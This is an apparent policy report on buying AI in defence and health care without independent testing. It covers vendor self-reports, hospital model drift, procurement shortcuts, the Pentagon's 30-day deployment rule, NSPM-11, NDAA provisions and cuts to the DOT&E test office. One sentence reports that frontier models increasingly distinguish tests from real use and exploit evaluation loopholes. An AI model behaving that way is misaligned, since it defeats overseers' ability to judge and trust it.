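# Buying AI for defence, energy and hospitals on short timelines: deployment without external evaluation

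## What external evaluation is, and why buyers skip it

Public bodies and the operators of essential services buy much of their artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies. Senator Gary Peters said in 2023 that commercial vendors had supplied over half of the AI tools used by US federal agencies. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) cites his figure, along with estimates that the share is even higher in local government. Five of the seven cities in the study had no capacity to build AI themselves. In 2024, 71 per cent of US hospitals reported using predictive AI, according to ASTP (2025), the technology policy office of the US health department.

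Buyers in defence, energy and health care have to find out whether a system someone else built will work where they plan to use it. One way is external evaluation, which is testing by a body that neither built the system nor gains from its sale or adoption. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI gets less of this scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. An error in these three sectors can injure people or interrupt supply, and buyers in all of them are adopting AI faster than outsiders test it.

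To judge a purchase, it helps to know who set the timetable, who tested the system, what the test found, and whether a bad result could have stopped the deal. If no result could have stopped it, the buyer had information but not assurance. Assurance is evidence that a system is fit for a stated use, checked by someone with the power to reject that evidence.

### Three kinds of evaluation

A typical example is a tool that reads patients' records and warns nurses which patients on a ward are likely to deteriorate. Predicting how inpatients' illnesses would progress was the most common use of predictive AI in ASTP's survey.

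In vendor self-evaluation, the developer or seller tests the tool before selling it and reports the results. The vendor knows how the model works and can run thousands of old cases through it cheaply. A hospital can learn from the report how well the tool separated patients who got worse from those who did not in the records the vendor chose, but not whether the vendor tried other records and left out the poor results, or how the tool would perform on the hospital's own wards.

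The hospital can then do a local evaluation by running the tool on its own past admissions, and later on live ones. *Uptake of Generative AI* describes in its methods the three such activities that US hospital surveys count: tests of accuracy, tests for bias, and monitoring after launch, all on the hospital's own data. The hospital would learn how many alarms to expect per shift and how many are right. But the department that asked for the tool may also run the test, and a hospital that has already announced the purchase has a reason to judge the result favourably. One hospital also sees few examples of any rare failure, and may not be able to tell a weak model from a fault in its own data feed.

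For an external evaluation, a university group or a government institute could run the same tool at several hospitals and publish the results. These would show whether the vendor's claim holds up, how much performance varies between sites, and which patients the tool misses everywhere. They would not show whether the nurses on a particular ward act on the alarm, so even a hospital with an excellent external report still needs to check that locally.

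Medical researchers use the similar term "external validation" for testing a model on data from a different source, whoever runs the test. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* distinguishes this from internal validation, which uses unseen records from the dataset that also supplied the training data. A vendor that tests its own tool on another hospital's records has therefore done external validation, even though no outside party has evaluated the tool.

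Auditors paid by vendors are harder to classify. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to have access to confidential material so they can verify the safety and security claims of companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They also cite the audit failures at Enron and Wirecard, and warn about auditors who get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Such auditors have a stake in their clients' success, which makes them less independent. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, a research organisation that carries out such reviews, so they have an interest in what it recommends.

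Public buyers mostly see vendors' evaluations of their own products, which often give little detail. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed copies of the GovAI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions that US state and local governments put to AI vendors. Twenty-one gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number for it. Where vendors did give scores, they often described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary". None used a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare one product with another. One vendor answered the question about performance by citing a 70 to 90 per cent cut in report-writing time, which is useful to a buyer but does not show whether the reports are right. The form is voluntary and competitors can read most completed copies, so a buyer who asks in confidence may get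 more information.

### Why a good score may not carry over

Suppose the vendor of the ward tool reports, truthfully, that it catches 80 per cent of the patients who deteriorate and stays silent for 90 per cent of those who do not. In the vendor's records, one patient in ten deteriorated. Out of 1,000 such patients the tool warns about 80 of the 100 who get worse and about 90 of the 900 who do not, so 47 per cent of its alarms are right. Now a hospital with milder cases installs it, and there only 20 patients in 1,000 deteriorate. The tool gives 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones. About one alarm in seven is right, although the model is the same and the vendor told no lie. (The numbers are invented; the arithmetic applies to any alarm for a rare event.)

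The 80 and 90 per cent figures also tend to fall in practice, because patients, equipment and record-keeping differ between hospitals. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* attributes most failures of predictive performance in health care AI to such differences between the population a model is tested on and the population it is used on. Its example is a sepsis warning model that did far worse in outside testing than its vendor had advertised. The orthopaedic guide cites a systematic review of deep-learning studies that tested their models on outside data. Most models did worse on that data, and almost a quarter of the studies reported a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only a minority of medical AI systems are ever tested this way, so the review provides little evidence about the rest.

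*From bedside to bench* finds that models commonly get worse in two ways when used outside the setting where they were developed. A model may become worse at ranking patients by risk, which researchers call discrimination. Or it may rank them properly but assign the wrong probabilities, which is a failure of calibration. For example, of the patients to whom it gives a 30 per cent risk, only 10 per cent may deteriorate. A hospital can often correct the probabilities by adjusting the model to local records, but someone has to find the error first.

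A test on stored records also leaves out the users and delays of a real ward. A nurse may stop reading the alarms after the thirtieth false one. An alarm may come after the doctor has ordered treatment, in which case a correct prediction changes nothing. The laboratory results the model needs may reach the live system hours later than the stored records suggest. General-purpose systems such as chatbots are harder to test because staff and the public will ask them things that no tester thought of.

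Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust the model, the software around it and the settings. At the end of 2025, assessments were mostly one-off, and companies often updated their systems without letting outside testers examine them again. A vendor that builds on another company's model may also know little about it. Several of the vendors in Kuehnert and colleagues' study said they could not see the training data or internals of the models in their own products.

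Passing even a skilled outsider's test before deployment proves less for the newest general-purpose models than it would for a pump or a drug. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, it has become more common for these models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

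### How public bodies buy, and the ways round

In the textbook sequence, a public buyer writes down what it needs, invites vendors to compete, tests the leading candidates before committing to one, accepts the product only if it meets the requirement, and monitors it in use.

Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities and found a different order, in which the first real chance to test a system came after the city had agreed to pay for it. In one city, ten employees were assigned to score each proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the qualifications of the vendor's team. They then met to choose three vendors to give live demonstrations. Technical reviewers asked about security, ease of set-up and fit with existing software. They did not usually ask whether the system worked, because people tend to assume that ordinary software does what its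 makers programmed it to do. The cities had to sign a contract before they could use anything behind a vendor's paywall.

That is the slow route. Buyers have several faster ones:

- In a direct award the buyer gives the contract to one vendor without competition, typically because the need is urgent or only one firm can meet it. Nobody then has to compare the product with a rival. City governments get a similar effect by "piggybacking" on a contract that another government has already negotiated, often without adding terms of their own.
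- AI can arrive as an addition to an existing contract. *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024) describes a purchase that did not start out as an AI purchase and ended up with an AI component that could affect how officials decide claims. Officials had no step at which to go back and review it. Vendors also switch on AI features in office software that a city already depends on.
- A pilot is small by design and so easily falls below the price at which the full rules begin. If staff come to rely on it, the pilot can turn into the permanent system, and the evaluation due at the start of a large purchase never comes.
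- A subscription may cost so little that an employee can pay for it with a government purchasing card, and some services are free.

One procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that price thresholds let a city sort purchases by risk, using dollar value as a proxy. Price is a poor proxy for the risk of AI. One of the cities ran a generative AI pilot for $5, and the software company Palantir gave New Orleans a predictive policing system for free. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities through these side routes. They base this judgement on interviews rather than a count of purchases, and armed forces and hospitals buy under other rules.

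### Why buyers skip the test

Buyers often skip external evaluation even when they have time for it. There are several plausible explanations, and each implies something different about a given purchase, so individual cases can be evidence for or against them.

Deadlines are easier to measure than errors. Anyone can see whether a system went live by the date set in a hospital's launch plan or by the US military's 30-day rule for new AI models. Errors surface late and in scattered places, and often nobody counts them. Bengio and colleagues give the lack of incident reporting and monitoring as one reason it is hard to tell how well current safety practices work. An official who delays a launch has to answer for it immediately, while one who launches a weak system may never hear about it. If this explains why a particular buyer skipped external evaluation, the order or contract is likely to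 specify a date but no error rate.

Cost also discourages external evaluation. A sound external test of a widely sold product would help every buyer, but the first to commission it pays for all of them, so each has a reason to wait. Brundage and colleagues see shared audits as the remedy, since agencies could rely on one assessment instead of each attempting its own, and some of the city employees wanted a third party to certify products for the same reason. This explains the lack of external evaluation much better than the lack of local evaluation, because a hospital's test on its own patients is of little use to anyone else and no other hospital will run it.

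A lack of skills and money looks like the better explanation for why buyers skip local testing. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, a trade-press account of a national study, reports that 61 per cent of US hospitals using predictive models had checked them for accuracy on their own data and 44 per cent had checked for bias. Of the same hospitals, 79 per cent used models from the company that supplied their electronic records. The University of Minnesota, whose own Paige Nong led the study, reported that hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to evaluate their models. The percentages may overstate how much hospitals test, because the hospitals were reporting on themselves and ASTP found that fewer evaluated all or most of their models than evaluated any. In the cities, the difficulty was often in interpreting the results. A privacy specialist said that her department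 asks vendors for a statistic on how closely predictions match outcomes, and then does not know whether the answer is good. If skill is the main obstacle, armed forces with professional test organisations should do better.

Vendors also control access to the systems that need testing. They refused to give cities training data or accuracy figures for each demographic group, and sometimes refused to answer at all, usually citing intellectual property. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of frontier models get the same access as an ordinary user and depend on the developer's goodwill for anything more. But buyers have some leverage. When one vendor told a city's IT director that basic performance information was proprietary, she stopped the purchase because city policy required an AI review before approval. In other cities the reviewers had no such power and the purchases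 went ahead. The largest customers should have the most leverage, so a vendor's refusal alone doesn't explain why a defence ministry would accept one.

Secrecy may be one reason buyers skip external evaluation. Only people with a security clearance can test a system on a classified network, and few of them are both expert in AI and free of ties to the vendor or the programme. Grid operators keep the layout of their control systems confidential, and hospitals protect patients' records. Yet financial auditors and penetration testers, whom companies hire to try to break into their networks, routinely see confidential material under strict terms. Secrecy makes outside testing slower and the pool of testers smaller, but it does not rule testing out. It is fair to ask an organisation that says otherwise whether anyone tried to arrange it.

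Finally, each party may assume that another has checked. Seven of the 19 city employees thought that monitoring and audits were the vendor's job. In the forms that Kuehnert and colleagues read, vendors pointed to the customer's data and use of the product, or to the company whose model they had built on. The coalition of governments that issues the form mainly checks whether vendors have filled it in, and less whether the answers are accurate. Three-quarters of hospitals told ASTP that more than one entity was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, but that figure does not show whether more than one entity actually does the evaluation or each leaves it to another.

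### The case for buying first

Some buyers skip external evaluation on purpose because waiting also carries risks. A ward without the warning tool goes on missing patients whom even a mediocre tool would have caught. The tool should be compared with what staff do now, which has usually had no external evaluation either. Testing requirements can also go wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI risk policy generally, in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. A testing rule written for last year's models could easily become one of those entrenched, ineffective measures.

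Buyers also learn things from using a system in the field that they cannot learn in a laboratory. Johnson and colleagues cite research on how hard it is to foresee harms before deployment. One city bought a gunshot detection system and got neither performance figures nor guidance from the vendor, so its staff devised their own measures and learned from the system in operation. Bengio and colleagues list field testing as an accepted method that complements model testing but does not replace it.

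The strength of this argument depends on whether the buyer can act on what it learns. Several city employees regretted their contract terms once harms had appeared, and cities seldom renegotiated. One city stopped paying for Zoom over its AI notetaker; others could not switch off AI features in software they needed every day. Live use also makes the evidence harder to interpret. If a nurse responds to a warning and the patient recovers, the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm. Errors during live use also harm patients, or civilians near a target, who had no part in the decision. Buying first is easiest to defend where errors are minor and reversible and the buyer can leave.

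In a silent trial, the hospital runs the system on live data and records its outputs without acting on them. This gives some evidence of how the system would perform in use, without exposing patients to its errors. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends a silent trial between tests on old records and use at the bedside, because it checks the data feed and the fit with daily work as well as the predictions. The trial takes time, since the hospital has to wait for enough patients to deteriorate, and it cannot show how staff will respond to alarms, because they don't see them during the trial.

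## The US military's 30-day rule for new AI models

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), told his commanders that he wanted the newest commercial AI models in service within 30 days of their public release. A hospital, by comparison, can wait months for enough live cases to judge a tool. Hegseth's six-page memorandum, the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), covers a workforce of three million. It sets about ten deadlines but does not specify an acceptable error rate.

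### What Hegseth ordered

The rule instructs the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which runs the department's AI programmes, to agree a schedule with vendors that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". Read strictly, this means the department must be able to deploy a new model in that time, not that it must deploy every one. But Hegseth also made deployment within 30 days "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. A vendor that needs 60 days is therefore at a disadvantage against one that needs 20, even if the slower vendor's model is more accurate. He also wants continued updates, so any test result would soon apply to a model that the department had replaced.

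In a passage on "blockers" that the department must eliminate, Hegseth lists testing with contracting, hiring and the authorization to operate, the formal decision that a system's security risk is acceptable on a given network. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts testing as one of those policies. The wording is clumsy and could also mean that the department should remove obstacles to testing, but *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a 2026 paper from George Washington University's law school, also reads it as calling testing a blocker.

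Hegseth set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, to remove obstacles. It can waive "non-statutory" requirements, which exist only in the department's own directives and manuals, but not Acts of Congress. It can also refer other disputes to senior officials. The memorandum does not require the board to publish its waivers or replace any safeguard it removes. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, pointed out the missing safeguards to the trade publication WashingtonExec (2026). She called 30 days "an extraordinary pace" for a department that had spent years building its testing and assurance frameworks.

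It is hard to establish what the board has waived. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) credits the Pentagon with removing barriers that should have gone long ago, but it does not name any waivers.

The department measures success mostly by speed and use. Each month, the CDAO must report how fast each priority project deploys its systems and how long each update cycle takes. It must also measure "AI system usage and mission impact", and systems' continued funding will depend largely on those figures. Mission impact could include errors, such as a tool sending a convoy down the wrong road. But Hegseth did not define the term, and usage can rise while a tool gives wrong answers that nobody has noticed.

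He did order one test of what the models produce, giving the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity", which also became a primary criterion for purchases. The passage is mainly about keeping "ideological" tuning out of the models, which suggests that "objectivity" does not mean factual accuracy. If the office did read it that way, the department would have something close to an accuracy test. *Governance as a "Blocker"* also objects that contracting officers have no method for checking whether a model complies.

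The same passage gave the department 180 days to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, a clause that stops vendors from forbidding legal uses. Vendors forbid some uses on ethical grounds, but they may forbid others because their models are not reliable enough. *Governance as a “Blocker”* argues that the clause makes the government responsible for managing such risks. Retirements, buyouts and job cuts are shrinking the staff who would have to manage them.

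Hegseth justified all this by writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend. His claim is probably true of some uses and false of others. A clerk who gets a flawed drafting assistant a year early can correct its letters, but an officer who acts on a false intelligence summary may have no chance to correct the mistake. Hegseth gave no figures for either risk. He ordered detailed records of speed but none of errors, so the department could be wrong about the comparison for a long time without finding out.

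### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

The department had begun its widest rollout a month before the memorandum. On 9 December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a website where staff can use commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini for Government. The announcement, the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), offers two reasons to trust the tools: they hold security certificates for sensitive but unclassified information, and Gemini checks its answers against Google Search. The certificates cover data protection, not the accuracy of a model's answers. The department claims that the search check "dramatically reduces" the risk of invented answers, but it gives no figure and cites no test, much like the vendors who named a performance measure on their GovAI FactSheets and left out the number.

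In January Hegseth announced that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join the site later that month. In the department's own report of the speech, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Lopez includes Hegseth's thanks to Musk but doesn't mention any test that Grok had passed. Hegseth also promised that the world's leading models would "very soon" be on every classified network.

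That promise ran into a dispute over contract terms. Until May the department had authorized only one vendor of frontier models for its most highly classified networks, evidently Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic's contract barred using Claude for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors, and a legal battle followed. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays by Nguyen and Horowitz that the Council on Foreign Relations published in June 2026, gives the fullest short account.

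In this dispute, the Pentagon was willing to break with a company whose model US forces were using in the Iran campaign. A buyer that depends on a vendor may feel unable to refuse it anything, including secrecy about performance, but the Pentagon could presumably have been as firm in demanding test results. The dispute was over who decides how the military uses a model, not how well the model works.

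On 1 May the department announced agreements with a group of companies to run their models on classified networks. The official number is eight, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Kane and Chaudhry write that the number of authorized vendors rose from one to eight, but the Breaking Defense article they link to reported seven. They may have added one existing vendor to seven new ones. That would not explain why the White House counts eight agreements in May, unless another company signed after the first announcement.

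The fact sheet mentions no evaluation of any of these models before the agreements, though government testers may have done some testing in secret. The only public evidence is security approval for GenAI.mil and signed agreements for the classified networks. A commander could not learn from either how often a model misreads an intelligence report, or whether a poor test result could have kept it off the network.

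Some of the department's newer rules do include checks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, approved on 31 August. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified and review it about as rigorously as code written by hand, or more so. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to security or safety. For proprietary software, developers may use only AI services that have passed a formal cybersecurity approval, and they must record which models and versions they used.

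This arrangement can keep up with monthly model releases because reviewers check each piece of output instead of the model. It suits code, which a reviewer can read and run, much better than a summary of 200 field reports, which a reviewer would have to read all 200 reports to check.

GenAI.mil is one of seven "pace-setting projects" in the January memorandum. Another is a network of AI agents to support battle management, from campaign planning to strikes. Hegseth wanted the first demonstrations within six months, by 9 July. Kane and Chaudhry write that the department missed this deadline and has made no statement about the status of the projects. Much of their evidence for the missed deadline seems to be the lack of a statement. Hegseth had asked for demonstrations to senior officials, not the public, so some may have taken place unannounced.

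### What the president's memorandum added

On 5 June President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which replaced a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject. The new memorandum applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders them to move faster on AI and to test it.

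Agencies must make the most advanced models widely available "without delay". The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also had 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so they could quickly take on new models from several vendors.

Agencies must use testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Some of the definitions are demanding. A robust system, for example, must maintain its performance even outside the conditions its makers intended, which few vendor benchmarks measure. However, Trump set no pass mark and did not specify that the tests must come before deployment. Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), takes the standard to mean testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. That reading is sensible, but an agency in a hurry could interpret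 the standard differently.

Vendors may not disable, degrade or materially modify a system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This clause is aimed mainly at the "kill switch", a vendor's power to turn a system off in a dispute. It could also help testers. Brundage and colleagues found that developers often change their models after an outsider has examined them, and an agency that has to approve each material change at least knows when its last test is out of date. An agency that wants every new model within 30 days will have to approve many such changes.

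Two deadlines matter most for testing:

- Within 120 days, by 3 October, the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard TEVV methodologies. They were to send them to two officials, the president's science and technology adviser and the National Cyber Director, for review before any publication. Parts may be classified. The authors could therefore have met the deadline without the public hearing of it, and delivery remains unconfirmed.
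- Within 90 days, by 3 September, the Pentagon had to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The existing version requires senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before use. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, was still arguing in July over what the update should contain. There is no clear sign that the department issued it on time, though a lack of press coverage is weak evidence. Congress should know, because an earlier law entitles its defence committees to a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive.

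The 30-day rule comes from Hegseth's January memorandum, though commentators sometimes attribute it to NSPM-11. Kane and Chaudhry, for example, write that NSPM-11 mandates the deployment of new models within a month and does not identify an office responsible for assurance. NSPM-11's only 30-day limit applies to exceptions to its rule that agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agencies have 30 days to report any exception they grant. Trump also named the officials who must write the testing methodologies, but Kane and Chaudhry are right that he directed no money to the work. They also have a point about responsibility, because he made no particular office responsible for checking that each agency has used the methodologies.

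Even if the methodologies are excellent, using them will not amount to external evaluation. According to Nguyen, frontier models under Biden went for voluntary testing to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian body in the Commerce Department. NSPM-11 moves the testing to the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, and the Pentagon is under orders to adopt AI quickly. The NSA's testers do not work for the vendors and can see classified uses that a university could not, but they are doing local evaluation for a buyer that has already decided to buy.

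### The argument over speed

Officials say the US is in a race and that a slow military will lose it. When GenAI.mil opened, Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Barrier Removal Board, said there was "no prize for second place". In the White House memorandum, Trump adds that rival states are already using AI for military purposes with little regard for human oversight.

The war in Ukraine provides the most concrete evidence. Drones account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times on Hegseth's 30 September speech. Hegseth said war was changing faster than "the process to support it". An approval process designed for ships and aircraft can take years, and by then a vendor will have withdrawn the model under review. But Ukraine's experience is mostly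 with cheap drones, whose operators can usually see whether they hit. It is weaker evidence for giving chatbots to three million people, who may not notice a wrong answer.

Hegseth applied the same thinking to defences against drones in a memorandum of 28 September, which ExecutiveGov summarises in *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Some of the memo's rules would speed up testing without weakening it. The services must accept each other's test results, and nobody may repeat a safety review unless a material change has created a new risk. Officials can grant interim approval where testing indicates low or manageable risk. However, the memo makes it safer for an official to approve a request than to reject it, because an official who rejects one must sign a written explanation and send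 it to a central task force, and ExecutiveGov describes no similar duty for one who approves.

Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon has removed barriers without building the staff, policies and test facilities that should replace them, though they do not want the old process back. A general-purpose model does many tasks and changes constantly, so a single test before launch is not enough, and evaluation has to continue for as long as the model is in use. They also argue that haste is self-defeating, because operators who do not know where a model fails will either trust it too much or learn to avoid it. If soldiers avoid a tool, it has not been adopted, even if deployment figures suggest otherwise.

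They cite HalluLens as evidence of unreliability. On this benchmark, frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. When asked about things that do not exist, models invented answers up to 94 per cent of the time. The benchmark dates from spring 2025, several generations of models ago, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models the department is deploying now would perform. The spread is more relevant, because if models released at about the same time can differ threefold, a buyer has good reason to test the one it is about to install.

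Thirty days is enough time for a useful test if the preparation is done beforehand. In a hypothetical example, the department wants to be 95 per cent sure that a model makes a serious error in fewer than one in 100 intelligence summaries. By standard statistics, it needs about 300 summaries in a row without such an error. If checking each one takes an analyst an hour, ten analysts can finish in four working days, but only if someone has already collected the source reports and agreed on what counts as serious. The result would cover only that task, and it would take longer to find out how officers behave once they are used to the tool. Testing might still be ruled out if the department treats it as an obstacle to the deadline.

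The critics disagree about how much NSPM-11 improves matters. Nguyen thinks it requires both speed and safeguards. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits and approves of holding commanders responsible for how they use AI, but he doubts whether this administration will carry out the memorandum. EPIC, a privacy organisation, dismisses the assurances about constitutional rights as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). *Governance as a “Blocker”*, which deals only with the January memorandum, argues that the greatest danger is the combination of broad powers to waive rules and a shrinking staff to judge when a waiver is safe. That argument still applies after June because NSPM-11 leaves the Barrier Removal Board in place.

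### What Congress requires

Congress can make testing compulsory because the board cannot waive a statute. It usually legislates on defence policy through the annual National Defense Authorization Act. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for the 2026 fiscal year, many of them meant to speed up adoption.

Section 1533 is the closest to an assurance requirement. It requires the department to form a team that will write a standard framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and testing procedures, and guidelines for buying future ones. The framework is due in June 2027, and the department has until 1 January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A model that reached GenAI.mil in early 2026 could spend almost two years in use before the law required anyone to assess it. If the department keeps to Hegseth's schedule,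 it will have replaced that model many times by then. Basumallik and colleagues accept that the task is difficult and that Congress sometimes sets deadlines that are too short, but they worry that this one is too long given how fast AI is developing.

The section has other weaknesses. Congress set no minimum performance, so the department will decide for itself what counts as a pass. Only systems with at least 500 users a year count as "major". Basumallik and colleagues point out that this could exclude some of the most powerful systems, which may have few users but very consequential uses. The CDAO leads the team, and Hegseth has told that office to deploy new models within 30 days and report on its speed every month. He therefore judges the office on deployment, even though it would also be responsible for delaying a model.

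Several other provisions bear on testing:

- Section 1513 requires a security framework for AI, covering threats such as tampering with training data. In applying it to contractors, the department must weigh the cost of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks. Hegseth's memorandum had settled that comparison in advance.
- Section 1534 promotes "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where staff can try out AI without affecting live systems. Congress cared at least as much about training and familiarity as about testing.
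- Section 1535 creates a committee of senior officials to plan for much more advanced AI, including how to evaluate it. The committee has no budget or staff of its own. At the end of June there was no public sign that it existed, though the department had no duty to announce it.
- Section 1061 requires the department to tell Congress within 30 days, with reasons, when it waives Directive 3000.09 for a weapon. The notice must be unclassified, apart from an optional annex. Congress could have demanded the same of the Barrier Removal Board, but the act became law before Hegseth created it.

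Programme managers must meet both Hegseth's 30-day requirement and Congress's binding rules in the act on cybersecurity, assessment teams and sandboxes. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper by Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer, compares the two and proposes a framework for following both. NSPM-11 has complicated this by ordering a review of purchasing procedures within 120 days. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell how that review would fit with the guidelines that the section 1533 team is writing on a much longer schedule.

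The act for fiscal 2027 could change these rules. Basumallik and colleagues report that the draft bills contain provisions on AI procurement and autonomous weapons. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's was still its armed services committee's text, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). One section of the Senate committee's bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and its own authority over operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Such a command might test systems faster than a separate office would, but its purpose would be to promote those same systems.

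Negotiators were still working on a final text in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections and have promised more oversight of AI companies and government technology. The new Congress will be able to examine the report from the committee on advanced AI, which is due by 31 January 2027 and must include a policy on evaluation.

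## The shrinking of the Pentagon's independent test office

In 1983 Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to find out whether American weapons work before the armed forces buy them in bulk. The Director's office, also called DOT&E, checks the services' own tests of new equipment. On 27 May 2025, seven months before he announced the 30-day rule, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff to 30.

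### What the office can and cannot stop

An operational test is a field test in realistic combat conditions, with the equipment operated by ordinary soldiers, sailors or pilots rather than the engineers who built it. The armed services run the tests. For a major programme, the Director must approve the plan in writing beforehand and afterwards report to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the equipment is effective and suitable for combat. PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* reproduces the statute, which makes the office independent of the officials who buy weapons, gives the Director access to any record in the department and lets the Director communicate directly with the secretary.

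Congress created the office after a run of scandals. In an August letter to Hegseth (Senator Warren's office, 2026), members of the armed services committees mention the M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The Senate vote for the office was 91 to 5.

The office belongs to the department that buys the weapons, so its work is local rather than external evaluation. It is still much more independent than a hospital department testing a tool it asked for, because its staff do not answer to the people running the programme and the manufacturer's employees generally may not take part in the tests of a major weapon.

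Under the law in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, a major weapon cannot go beyond a small initial production run until the services have finished the operational test and Congress has received a report from the test office's Director. Even a negative report meets this condition. The Director can hold up a programme by refusing to approve its test plan, but cannot veto it over a bad result. The department can also start using a weapon before the decision on full production, in which case the report follows "as soon as practicable". CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* therefore overstates the office's power when it says that no weapon can legally enter full production without the office's signoff.

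### Whether the duty covers AI

Major weapon systems must undergo operational testing before they go beyond an initial production run. This requirement does not cover a chatbot subscription, which is not a weapon system and has no production run. The Director must review all operational testing in the department, but has nothing to review for a chatbot if nobody tests it.

The Director could still choose to oversee a service like GenAI.mil, which is open to three million people. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives three criteria for the office's oversight list: high cost, strong interest from Congress or the department, and equipment that provides or enables a critical capability in war. GenAI.mil could plausibly qualify on the second. The third also covers any "militarily significant change" to a weapon, which could include a software update. But the legal barrier applies only once,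 before full production, and not to later updates of a weapon already in service.

In December 2025 Congress loosened the rules for software further. Section 218 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 exempts new software programmes from the initial operational test. The service in charge must still write a test strategy and collect data throughout the programme's life, and the government must own the raw data. For programmes on the oversight list, the Director can see all that data and must evaluate it independently, but may not require a particular test or prior approval of the plan.

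The compulsory test therefore does not apply to most commercial AI. A model that the department treats as a subscription service is not a major weapon programme, and section 218 removes the test if the department sets up a new software programme around the model. The test of a whole missile or aircraft should still cover any AI component inside it.

Section 218 replaces a single test with evaluation throughout a programme's life, as Kane and Chaudhry recommend for AI models. But continuous evaluation needs people who can read the data as it arrives, and by the time Congress passed the act, Hegseth had removed most of the office's analysts.

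### What Hegseth cut

The Department of Defense's two-page *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) limits the office to 30 civilian posts and 15 service members, with no more than one senior executive. Everyone else was to receive a redundancy notice within seven days. Contracting officers also had seven days to end all contractor support. After 60 days, the office could ask for some of it back, subject to review by the deputy secretary. Defense Secretary Hegseth put Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, in charge. Quade was still "performing the duties" of the Director when he signed the annual report in March 2026. The law provides for a Director whom the Senate has confirmed and whose removal the president must explain to Congress. An acting head picked by the secretary is in a weaker position to contradict him.

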